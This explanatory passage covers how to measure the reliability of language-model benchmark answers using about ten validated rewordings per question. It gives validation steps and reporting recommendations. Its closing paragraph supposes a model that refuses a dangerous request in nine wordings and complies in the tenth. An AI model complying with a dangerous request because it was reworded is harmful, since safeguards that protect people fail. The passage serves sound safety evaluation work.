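Ten rewordings per question is a reasonable number for measuring reliability. In the BenchDrift experiments, ten rewordings revealed 93% of the problems that the full set showed to be unstable, while five revealed 74% and one revealed 30%. The 93% somewhat overstates how well ten rewordings work, because the full set contained only about 13, so a sample of ten was bound to reveal most of the same problems. For a more accurate average score, adding questions usually helps more than going beyond two or three rewordings of each.

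With ten rewordings per question, even 1% of bad ones could lower a perfect model's every-wording score to about 90%, so validation has to be strict. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the kinds of rewording in advance. Keep personas, added questions and changes of format separate from ordinary paraphrases.
2. Have two LLMs that aren't under test write and check about 15 rewordings of each question, and keep ten valid ones. Give every model the same set.
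3. Ask the published question 11 times as well, with the same settings. If the answers vary, the wording isn't the only cause of instability.
4. Grade all the answers in the same way, without showing the grader which wording produced them. Check for answers that stop early or don't follow the required format.
5. Have two people who haven't seen the model's answers read every rewording that changed a result and a random sample of the others. Removing bad rewordings only where a model failed would raise its score unfairly.
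6. Remove invalid rewordings for all the models and recalculate the scores.

Having two people read all 5,000 rewordings of 500 questions would take about 67 hours at the speed of the PAWS raters. If 5% of the rewordings changed a result, reading only those would take about three and a half hours, plus the time to read the random sample.

The published results should include:

- the ordinary and average scores, with confidence intervals that treat all the wordings of a question as one group
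- the best-case and every-wording scores, with the number of rewordings per question
- the share of questions that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, with refusals counted separately
- how much the answers varied when the wording stayed the same
- the share of rewordings that the judge and the human readers rejected
- the rewordings themselves, unless publishing them would spoil a private test.

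For a safety test, the readers should also confirm that each rewording keeps the same stakes, options and level of danger. The tester should report changes on individual prompts as well as the overall rate, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in nine wordings and complies in the tenth is still unsafe.
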